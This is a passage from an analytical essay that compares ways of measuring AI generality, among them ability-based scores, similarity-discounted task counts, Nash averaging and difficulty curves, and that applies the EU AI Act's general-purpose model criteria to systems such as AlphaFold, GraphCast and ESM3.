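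Even the 16% depends on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would roughly double.

### What happens when two abilities merge

Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has also published a list of 16 broad human abilities that counts storage and retrieval as one.

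Suppose we follow McGrew's list on this point and give the merged ability the average of the two old scores. GPT-5 scored 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval, so it gets 20% for memory. With nine abilities of equal weight, its total rises from 57% to 61%. If we instead merge reading and writing with mathematics, where it scored 100% on both, its total falls to 52%. In general, merging two of *n* abilities changes the total by

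$$\frac{T - m}{n - 1}$$

where *T* is the old total and *m* is the average score of the two merged abilities. The total therefore rises if the system is worse at those two than it is overall, and falls if it is better.

These two mergers put GPT-5's total anywhere from 52% to 61% without changing any of its answers. This 9-point range is nearly a third of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, so equal weights can show that GPT-5 improved a lot on GPT-4 but not precisely how close it is to AGI.

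Stricter averages make the problem worse. They stop strengths from hiding a serious weakness, so the score depends heavily on the decision to count that weakness as a separate ability. For example, merging storage with retrieval removes GPT-5's only zero, which raises its geometric mean from 0% (or 16% with Fourati's adjustment) to 54% and its harmonic mean from 0% to 46%.

Psychology does not settle how many abilities there are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists ten, but a different ten. Its list counts memory as one ability, puts sight and hearing together under perception, and has separate entries for metacognition and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware.

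*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and finds that a single dimension accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. CHC theory groups abilities by which test results go together, so someone who counts abilities this way could conclude that the five tests measure one ability. However, none of them measures hearing or long-term memory, where results might not follow the same pattern.

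### Abilities that people lack

Like O\*NET's list of jobs, a list of abilities based on human psychology leaves out anything that people cannot do, so it does not count AlphaFold's ability to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that AI systems are likely to have cognitive processes that people do not.

Its main reply is that the framework aims to cover the breadth of human intelligence, not all possible cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise define AGI by comparison with one well-educated adult, not with the combined abilities of educated people.

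This reply works well for definitions of human-level AI. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues added an eleventh ability, predicting a molecule's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold's score would rise from about 0% to 9%. If GPT-5 couldn't do it, its total would fall from 57% to 52%. Well-educated adults would also score zero on it, so they would no longer reach 100% on a scale meant to describe them.

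The reply is weaker for other purposes. A regulator worried about new biological weapons, for example, has no reason to ignore an ability because humans lack it. Yet adding one such ability to the list would raise AlphaFold's score by only 9 percentage points. For AlphaFold to count as general, someone would have to add many such abilities, and would then need a rule for telling them apart.

Another reply is that the basic abilities may not be specifically human. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that humans, animals and machines may share a moderate number of them. Zhou and colleagues' list draws on research into animals and AI as well as people. They think some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, are not very informative about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two categories a fifth of the total score. Without them, GPT-5 would score 62.5% instead of 57%.

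This shows that lists of abilities can move away from human psychology. But Zhou and colleagues also want people to be able to understand and apply every scale, so their list would still leave out any ability that people could not recognise.

The same task can also require different abilities in different systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe language models that make up for poor long-term memory by keeping huge amounts of text in working memory. A person who answers questions about last week's meeting needs long-term memory, while a model may only need the transcript in working memory. Counting the abilities a task requires therefore involves specifying who or what is doing it.

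### Abilities needed by the four systems

In the table, each system again counts as competent at the work it was built for. The first two columns use Burden and colleagues' four domains and require competence in at least three. The last column uses Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, with a breadth threshold of 50%. The entries for the protein, weather and code models are estimates, since none of these papers tested such systems.

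| System | Four domains, without step 2 | Four domains, with step 2 | Ten human abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Depends on how someone rates protein questions: either | Excluded: narrow | About 0%: narrow |
| Weather model | Depends on how someone rates forecasts: either | Excluded: narrow | About 0%: narrow |
| Code model | 3 or 4: general | 3 or 4: general | Probably under 50%: narrow |
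| General language model | 4: general | 4: general | 27% for GPT-4, 57% for GPT-5: either |

The code model is general in the second column because programming requires nearly every ability that Burden and colleagues measure. A programmer must understand a request, find a faulty line among thousands, learn an unfamiliar tool from examples and reason about what the program will do. Hendrycks and colleagues also test sight, hearing and general knowledge, which a model that only programs may lack.

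Counting abilities can therefore give a different result from counting subjects. A pastry cook may need all five of the kitchen's abilities and still make only pastry. Similarly, a model that works only on software can qualify as general-purpose under Burden and colleagues' four domains, even though it would be useless for translating a letter.

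## Measures that discount similar tasks or use difficulty instead

Counting tasks or abilities requires deciding whether each pair is the same or different. This is hard for programming in Java and programming in C#, because someone who can do one already knows much, but not all, of what the other requires. A measure of breadth can avoid this decision by counting similar tasks as less than one each, by giving copies of a task no extra weight, or by ignoring task boundaries and measuring the difficulty of the problems a system solves.

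### Counting similar tasks as less than one each

Ecologists face the same problem with species. Ten species of beetle make an island less diverse than a beetle, a fern, a heron and seven other very different species would, although both lists have ten entries. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, argue that a realistic measure of biodiversity should reflect the differences between species as well as how common each one is. Their measure gives an *effective number* of species, which is the number of equally common and completely different species that would be just as diverse. One version of it is

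$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, p_j\, Z_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of species *i* in the community and $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity of species *i* and *j*, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The double sum is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random, so *D* is simply one divided by that average.

Leinster and Cobbold write about species, and the applications to tasks below are not theirs. Suppose a code model works in three programming languages that count equally, and any two different languages have a similarity of 0.8. There are nine ordered pairs of languages, including three that pair a language with itself. Those three have similarity 1, and the other six have similarity 0.8. The average is 7.8/9, or about 0.87, so the three languages count as 1/0.87, or about 1.15, tasks.

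For *n* equally weighted languages with similarity *s* between each pair, the formula becomes

$$D = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)s}$$

With a similarity of 0.8, 100 languages count as 1.25 tasks, and adding more never raises the count above 1.25. With a similarity of 0.2, they count as 4.8 tasks, and the limit is 5.

Discounting similar tasks improves on the plain count. If every pair of proteins has a similarity of 0.8, AlphaFold's 214 million predictions count as 1.25 tasks, and dividing proteins more finely cannot raise the number further. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) similarly accepts that the division into species may be somewhat artificial, but notes that similarity values make this matter less.

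### Why the Vendi score is higher

The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, is also an effective number that depends on similarities. Researchers use it to measure the diversity of data, and *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to the skills that an AI agent learns by trial and error. To calculate it for *n* equally weighted items, one divides the table of similarities by *n* and finds its *eigenvalues*, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These are the sizes of the independent components that make up the table, and they add up to 1. The score is

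$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is highest when they are all equal. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold's measure has the same range for equally weighted items, but the two scores can differ greatly between these extremes.

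| Number of languages | Similarity of each pair | Leinster and Cobbold | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 63.5 |

In the second row, one component of size 0.802 represents what all 100 languages share. The other 99, each of size 0.002, represent the differences between them. Together, these 99 make up about a fifth of the total but contribute most of the entropy.

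*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other *orders*, which give small components more or less influence. The order-2 version is one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Squaring makes the 99 small components almost disappear, so the score for 100 languages drops from 4.09 to 1.55. Squaring every similarity before using Leinster and Cobbold's formula also gives 1.55, which explains the gap between 1.55 and 1.25. Leinster and Cobbold's measure has different orders too, but they all give 1.25 here because each language is equally common and equally similar to the rest.

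The Vendi score also has no upper limit in this example. It doubles whenever the number of languages grows about 32-fold, so the 214 million proteins would count as about 77 tasks. With a threshold of ten tasks, AlphaFold is general by the Vendi score and narrow by Leinster and Cobbold's measure, although both use the same similarities.

Both numbers are valid, because they measure different things. Leinster and Cobbold's measure shows how alike two randomly chosen languages are. Someone who wants to know how much there is to learn might prefer a third count. If 100 languages all have the same 80% of their content in common and the other 20% of each is unique, they contain 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 20.8 languages' worth of content. The number of tasks therefore depends on both the similarities and how one chooses to combine them.

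### Choosing the similarities and weights

A user of these measures also has to decide how similar the tasks are. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes Leinster and Cobbold's measures as almost completely neutral about what similarity means. Similarity between tasks could be based on transfer between them, and the book gives several ways to define similarity between species.

One way to measure similarity is genetic. For proteins, the equivalent could be the share of positions at which two chains have the same amino acid. If all 20 kinds of amino acid were equally common, two unrelated chains would match at about 5% of positions by chance. Under Leinster and Cobbold's measure, a system does at least ten tasks exactly when the average similarity is 0.1 or less. An average similarity of 0.05 gives an effective number of 20, so AlphaFold would be general.

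The book also suggests measuring the similarity of two species by listing traits and calculating the share that both have or both lack. If the list includes every possible predicate, then by the ugly duckling theorem any two different instances agree on exactly half of them, so every similarity is 0.5. Any number of equally weighted instances then counts as fewer than two tasks, whether they are all proteins or a mixture of proteins, contracts and chess positions.

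If somebody has measured distances between tasks instead of similarities, *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a formula for converting them:

$$Z_{ij} = e^{-u D_{ij}}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance and *u* is a scaling factor. Suppose 100 programming languages are all at distance 1 from one another. They count as about 1.25 tasks if *u* is 0.22 and as about 4.8 if *u* is 1.6. The count ranges from one when *u* is zero to 100 when *u* is very large. It therefore depends on the choice of *u*, as it depended on the choice of grain before.

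Even when software calculates similarities automatically, a person has to choose which software to use. *seqme* (2025), a program for evaluating designed biological sequences, calculates a Vendi score from an *embedding*, a list of numbers with which an AI model describes each sequence. The user supplies both the embedding model and the rule for comparing two embeddings. A different model could produce higher or lower similarities for the same sequences.

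Effective numbers can also help divide instances into tasks. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) calculates the diversity of each group in a classification and splits the most diverse one. One could start with a single task and keep splitting this way, but would need a rule for when to stop.

Leinster and Cobbold's measure also depends on the weights chosen for the tasks. Suppose a system can translate letters and predict protein structures, and the two tasks have a similarity of 0. With equal weights, they count as two tasks. If somebody lists the protein task twice and gives all three entries equal weight, the measure falls to 1.8. With 214 million identical protein entries, it falls almost to 1, because two randomly chosen entries are nearly always both protein entries. Splitting the protein task's original weight among its copies keeps the measure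 at 2, but this requires knowing which entries are copies.

### Scores that ignore exact copies

Some methods for comparing AI systems detect duplicate tasks automatically. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) argue that adding a redundant copy of a task should not change how systems score, a property called duplication invariance. They propose *Nash averaging*, a weighted average whose weights come from a game between two imaginary players.

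The first player picks a system and wants it to score well. The second picks a task and wants the system to score badly. Both can choose at random, with any probabilities. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The second player's equilibrium probabilities are the task weights.

Suppose a language model scores 1 on translation and 0 on proteins, while AlphaFold does the reverse. If the second player picked either task more than half the time, the first player could always pick the system that scores 1 on that task and average more than 0.5. The second player therefore picks each task half the time, and both systems have a Nash average of 0.5.

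Adding a copy of the protein task raises AlphaFold's plain average from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the language model's from 1/2 to 1/3. In the game, the second player still picks a protein task half the time but splits that probability between the two copies. Both Nash averages stay at 0.5, as they would with 200 million copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give an example with a near copy. The first four columns of numbers below show their scores for three systems, and the last column shows the result of applying their method to those scores.

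| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near copy of task 3 | Average of the first three | Average of all four | Nash average, with or without the near copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the near copy moves C from last to first by the plain average but does not change the Nash averages. Nash averaging gives task 1 about 70% of the weight, task 3 about 30%, and the near copy none.

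Task 2 also gets no weight, even though it is not a copy of another task, so A gains nothing from scoring 93 on it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may assess systems on only a few tasks even when plenty of data are available, and that invariance to copies removes any way to give important tasks more weight. For example, a hospital that cares mostly about one task could not increase its weight by listing it more often.

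### What counts as a copy

In Nash averaging, two tasks count as copies if each system in the comparison gets the same score on both, so whether they are copies depends on which systems are compared. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a difference between tasks unless it affects the scores of the systems tested.

To see the effect, suppose the protein, weather, code and general language models each score 1 on the areas they can handle and 0 on the others.

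| System | Language | Code | Proteins | Weather | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Code model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Protein-structure predictor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Weather model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under Nash averaging, listing proteins many times does not raise the protein predictor's score, but the language model's breadth does not raise its score either. The method treats translating letters, summarising reports and answering questions about contracts as copies of one task, because only the language model can do them. The language model ties with the protein predictor because each can do something that no other system can. Nash averaging therefore rewards systems for being hard to replace rather than for being broad.

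The code model's score shows a problem with the guarantee about copies. Language and code share a third of the weight, and the second player does equally well however that third is divided. Nash averaging then uses the most even division, which gives code 1/6. Listing translation and summarising separately divides the third among three tasks, and the code model's score falls to 1/9. Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem that copies make no difference therefore seems to need an exception for cases where several sets of weights are equally good.

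Small differences in scores can matter even more. If the language model scores 0.99 on code instead of 1, the second player moves the whole one-third weight from language to code, and the code model nearly or exactly ties with the leaders. If the language model instead scores 0.99 on language and 1 on code, code gets no weight, so the code model scores zero. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that slight changes in the data can make the weights jump like this.

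The second player also favors the hardest tasks. Suppose the example with only translation and proteins gains a task on disordered proteins, where AlphaFold scores 0.1 and the language model 0. All the weight for proteins moves to the new task. To balance the two systems, the second player then picks disordered proteins about 91% of the time, and both Nash averages fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. The language model's average falls because the new task is one that AlphaFold does badly on.

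Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash a "harsh master". If the tasks also include a tablet in an undeciphered script, which neither system can translate, the second player always picks it and both systems score zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried their method on 20 agents and 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores from 0 to 1. With this method, the human baseline tied with the best AI agents, although AI agents had seemed better than people on the plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the collection had too many games that suited the AI agents of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills. Duplication invariance is meant to reduce this kind of bias in choosing tasks.

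### Rating models against each other

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the focus on the hardest tasks by adding a third player. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks a task. Each of the first two receives their model's score minus their rival's, and the third receives the absolute difference between the two scores. The third player would gain nothing by picking the undeciphered tablet, because every model fails it equally.

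Games with three players can have many Nash equilibria, and finding them can take an impractical amount of computing. Marris and colleagues therefore use a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint plan for everyone's choices from which no player would gain on average by always choosing one fixed option instead. A model's rating is

$$r(m') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G(m', a_{-}) - G(a)\,\big]$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the plan's probability for a set of choices *a*, *G* is the player's payoff, and $a_{-}$ is what the other two players choose. The rating is thus the average change in payoff from always picking model $m'$. It is never above zero, and a rating close to zero is good.

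Several plans may qualify, so the method first minimizes the largest such change. It fixes the ratings that reach this limit, then repeats the process for the others. This produces a single set of ratings, even if more than one plan leads to it. Marris and colleagues prove that copying an option leaves the ratings unchanged, and explain that choosing the most even plan would not guarantee this.

In the example with translation and proteins, the language model and AlphaFold get equal ratings because their positions are symmetrical. Copying the protein task doesn't change the ratings. A second protein task also counts as an exact copy if every model scores lower on it by the same amount, since the ratings use only differences between models.

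On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, anybody can submit the same kind of question many times to help a favourite model. Deviation ratings also resist this manipulation if the questions are exact copies, which don't affect the ratings. But most repeated questions are near copies, and Marris and colleagues do not prove that the ratings are stable under small changes.

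Marris and colleagues tested the ratings on language models from 2024, using the 18 tasks in LiveBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with a particular strength such as writing code or summarising. They think a tie is the right result when no model is best at everything. That may be true for someone choosing a model, but a tie between models with different strengths is little help in judging which system is general, because a specialist can also be the best at something.

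### How difficulty can replace task boundaries

One could also call a system general if it does about equally well on every task. But Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that a system that fails every task would then be perfectly general. Variation in scores also depends on the units. Doubling scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3 to 6, 6, 4 and 6 increases their variation.

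In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. They want the measure not to depend on how tasks are divided into subject areas. By this definition, a cook who can make every simple dish but no complicated ones is general, while a cook who can make a soufflé but not toast is not.

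Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that a system solves. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

*Spread* measures how far the curve is from a single sharp drop, and *generality* is one divided by the spread:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose one system solves every problem up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder. Its capability $\Psi$ is 10 and $M = 50$, so its spread is $\sqrt{100 - 100} = 0$ and its generality is infinite. Another system solves half the problems at every level up to 20, so it is unreliable even on easy ones. Its capability is also 10, but $M = 100$, so its spread is $\sqrt{200 - 100} = 10$ and its generality is 0.1.

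Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied this to a test in which people and programs continue or complete a series of letters. They calculated the difficulty of each series from the computation needed to generate it. Two of the 12 programs, which were built around arithmetic progressions, had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some difficult series based on such progressions but failed simpler ones that followed a different pattern. The measure revealed this specialisation without anyone first sorting the series into kinds.

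In another experiment, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program was the most general. The experiment compared 419 programs that classify irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals, and it used the same flowers and the same answers for both measures. The first measure was the share of a flower's ten closest matches that belonged to a different species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. The second was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, and the most general program was a support vector machine, which separates species by drawing boundaries between them.

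### Whether splitting an area changes the curve

Relabelling tasks does not change the curve, because the share of problems solved at each level of difficulty is the same whether a test's 1,000 proteins are called one task, five tasks or 1,000 tasks. Capability and generality therefore stay the same too, which is a clear advantage over the breadth score.

But people often use a list of tasks to decide which problems go into a test. Suppose a tester draws 100 problems for each of four tasks, one about proteins and three about language, with each task's difficulties spaced evenly from 0 to 10. AlphaFold solves all the protein problems and nothing else, so it solves a quarter of the problems at every difficulty level. Its capability is 2.5, its spread is 4.33 and its generality is 0.23.

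If the tester splits proteins into five classes and again draws 100 problems for each task, proteins make up five eighths of the test. AlphaFold's capability rises to 6.25, while its generality falls slightly to 0.21. A test with all 214 million proteins and only three language problems would raise its capability to almost 10 and its generality to about 850. A test with only proteins would make its generality infinite. How finely the tester divides tasks can therefore still affect the scores, because it can change the mix of problems in the test.

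Problems about proteins and language also have to share one scale of difficulty. Suppose difficulty is the time a person would need without AI, and every protein problem is harder than every language problem. If language problems range in difficulty from 0 to 10 and protein problems from 10 to 20, a language model that solves all the language problems is infinitely general. AlphaFold has the same capability, 10, but the lowest generality possible at that capability, about 0.07, because it solves all the hard problems and none of the easy ones.

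If the scale put proteins below language, the verdicts would be reversed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose basing difficulty on the resources needed to solve a problem, but a person may need months of laboratory work for a protein that a trained model can solve with little computing.

In the simpler case of the weather model, how far ahead a forecast reaches is a natural measure of difficulty. By that measure, a model that forecasts everything well for a week and nothing well after that is fully general within weather, whether one counts GraphCast's 227 variables or the 69 its developers scored.

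### The four systems under each measure

The table uses the earlier assumption that the general language model can handle language and code, while each specialist can handle only its own area. The effective numbers use a similarity of 0.8 between any two items within a specialist's area and 0.2 between any two of the 12 task clusters used to test FLAN. The last two columns are for a test with equal numbers of problems about language, code, proteins and weather at every difficulty from 0 to 10. The verdicts use the threshold of ten tasks.

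| System and items counted | Leinster and Cobbold | Vendi score | Nash average | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor, 214,684,311 proteins | 1.25: narrow | 77: general | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| Weather model, 1,380 targets | 1.25: narrow | 7.0: narrow | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| Code model, 55 languages | 1.24: narrow | 3.6: narrow | 1/6 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| General language model, 12 clusters | 3.75: narrow | 10.4: general | 1/3 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

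In the last column, the general language model scores slightly lower on generality than the three specialists. This is because it solves half the problems at every level of difficulty, and a constant success rate of one half gives the largest spread of any constant rate. A system that solved nothing would have no spread and infinite generality, so the score means little unless capability is reported with it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also have a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. All four systems score 0 on it because their success on this test is unrelated to difficulty.

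Leinster and Cobbold's measure comes closest to what most people would expect. A threshold of ten is too high, since even the language model's 12 clusters count as only 3.75 tasks, but a threshold of two or three would make the language model general and all three specialists narrow. Splitting proteins, weather or code more finely would not change that result, as long as the similarity within each area stayed at 0.8. Someone could still change it by arguing that two proteins are less alike than that. At an average similarity of 0.2, the protein predictor's tasks would count as five, more than the language model's.

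## Legal tests for "a wide range of distinct tasks"

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Every company that offers an AI model in the EU therefore has to decide whether its model is general-purpose, even though researchers have not agreed on what counts as a distinct task.

These providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build products with them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a general-purpose model also poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, so providers of other models do not have these safety duties, however dangerous the models are. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission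 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The definition in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. This definition is similar to the breadth score, but it doesn't list the tasks or set thresholds.

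Under a shortcut in Recital 98, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a model should count as general and able to do a wide range of tasks if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a text. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce content such as text, audio, images or video.

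### Training compute and language

The Commission decided against an official list of tasks like the one Moës had suggested in 2022, because it considered a precise list unfeasible. It wanted conditions that are simple to check, and settled on an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- Training the model took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
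- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

For many language models, one can estimate the training compute as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, which gives about $1.66 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, enough to pass. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but learned from only 3.3 trillion tokens. It fails with $7.5 \times 10^{22}$, although it has nearly four times as many parameters as Recital 98 requires.

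The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission says it raised the figure because several of its earlier examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

The Commission chose language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and because it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality. In a footnote, it leaves open whether to use benchmarks in the future, which would allow tests like Burden and colleagues' four cognitive domains.

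### Exceptions for narrow models

The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that meets it is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Conversely, a model that fails it can exceptionally be general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently do such a range. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined. A provider who relies on an exception therefore still has to count tasks.

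The Commission gives eight examples of specialised models, each with $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold. Their jobs are:

- transcribing speech
- generating speech from text
- increasing the resolution of images
- filling in missing parts of images
- playing chess or video games
- modelling weather patterns or physical systems
- generating music from text
- generating sound effects

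The Commission considers none of these models general-purpose if it can competently perform only "a narrow set of tasks". The weather and game models also fail the language part of the criterion, while the other six meet both parts, so only the exception can exclude them. The image examples fit the criterion poorly because it requires generating images from text, and a model that sharpens photographs starts from a picture.

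The Commission's examples indicate how finely to divide tasks, but they don't explain why. The Commission treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks, although Balduzzi and colleagues counted 54 Atari games as 54 tasks. It treats modelling weather or physical systems the same way, although GraphCast forecasts 227 variables and Aurora also covers air pollution and ocean waves. The examples seem to follow how people ordinarily name jobs. "Transcribing speech" sounds like one job, even if the model transcribes a hundred languages.

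### The distinctness criterion behind each part

| Part of the law or guidelines | How it separates tasks |
|---|---|
| "A wide range of distinct tasks" in Article 3(63) | Leaves this open |
| A billion parameters, or $10^{23}$ FLOP | Does not separate tasks, but assumes that larger models with more training can do more of them |
| Generating language, or images or video from text | By type of output, and by the abilities that language brings |
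| The exception for a narrow set of tasks | By the ordinary names of jobs |

The assumption about size is reasonable for models that learn from varied text but much weaker for a model trained on a single subject, because more training may only make it better at that subject. The language requirement corrects for this by excluding large models that produce only protein structures or weather maps.

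Language also matters because it lets people ask for different things. But the Commission looks at what a model can produce rather than what users can request, so a speech transcriber meets the criterion and needs an exception.

The guidelines mostly give the expected results for the systems compared so far. AlphaFold and GraphCast do not meet the criterion because they do not generate language, and the weather example closely matches GraphCast. A general language model with enough training compute is general-purpose. A code model with the same compute also meets the criterion because the Commission counts code as text. Its provider could still argue that programming is a narrow set of tasks, and the examples do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

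The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the only one on the Commission's page for the guidelines.

### The protein model ESM3

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a harder case than AlphaFold because it does several kinds of work with proteins. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, trained it on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, with parts of each hidden for the model to fill in. A user can supply any combination of the three and ask for the rest. The researchers used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein. It glows in the laboratory, although its sequence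 is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

They trained the model in three sizes, and only the largest exceeds the Commission's final compute threshold.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Draft threshold of $10^{22}$ | Final threshold of $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | $6.72 \times 10^{20}$ and $2.7 \times 10^{21}$, in two training runs | Below | Below |
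| 7.7 billion | $2.47 \times 10^{22}$ | Above | Below |
| 98.5 billion | $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ | Above | Above |

All three model sizes have more than a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. Even the smallest therefore qualifies as general-purpose under Recital 98, although it falls below the compute threshold.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure of $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ for the smallest version, but Hayes and colleagues report it for the largest. The difference matters because the paper focuses on the small version, which people can download and a malicious user could most easily copy and run. The small version would fail the indicative criterion even if protein sequences counted as language, because its training compute is at least 37 times too low.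 Users can reach the larger versions only through the servers of the developer, EvolutionaryScale, which can filter requests.

### Two ways to include ESM3

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, wants the EU's AI Act to cover the most powerful biological models, because some could eventually help people make diseases more transmissible or deadly. She proposes two ways for the AI Office to do this without changing the Act.

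The AI Office could clarify that protein sequences are a language. The guidelines do not require language to be human, and EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* calls the model "a frontier language model for the life sciences". Amino acids combine into different proteins, much as words combine into sentences with different meanings. With that clarification, the largest ESM3 would meet both parts of the criterion.

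This reading is too broad. It would mean that a chess program generates language, because chess moves are written in letters and numbers, yet the Commission uses chess as an example of a model that may generate none. The Commission also added a footnote saying that text includes code, but added nothing about proteins. Qureshi and colleagues likewise conclude that the guidelines leave little room for any language except human language.

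Alternatively, the AI Office could use the exception for models that fail the criterion but are general anyway. Hopkins argues that ESM3 communicates in sequences, stores knowledge about biology and reasons across sequence, structure and function, and that these abilities match the Commission's reasons for choosing language. This approach is more promising because it depends on what ESM3 can do rather than on the meaning of "language". It could also cover the smaller versions, since a model can qualify this way whatever its training compute.

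Hopkins extends the argument to narrower biological models whose outputs other models can use. For example, one model could write a viral genome and another could predict how dangerous the virus would be. But a weather forecast is also useful to many other programs, such as those that manage power grids or plan shipping routes. Article 3(63) lists integration into other systems as a separate condition, so meeting that condition cannot establish that a model does many tasks.

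### How many tasks ESM3 does

Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks:

- generating new protein sequences
- predicting a protein's structure
- inverse folding, which means finding a sequence that folds into a given structure
- describing a protein's function
- designing a protein over several rounds

They consider it unclear whether these five tasks are "a wide range of distinct tasks". One of them, designing a protein in rounds, may also be the other four done in succession, which would leave only four.

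Counting by inputs and outputs gives different numbers. There are six ways to predict one of the three properties from another, such as structure from sequence or sequence from function. If combinations count, there are 19 tasks. A user can supply, request or omit each property, which gives $3^3 = 27$ possibilities, but in $2^3 = 8$ of them the user requests nothing. With a threshold of ten tasks, ESM3 is narrow on the list of five and general on the list of 19.

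Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. They blame the Act's ambiguous wording and the Commission's focus on human language. They also point to the example of models for "physical systems", which closely matches ESM3.

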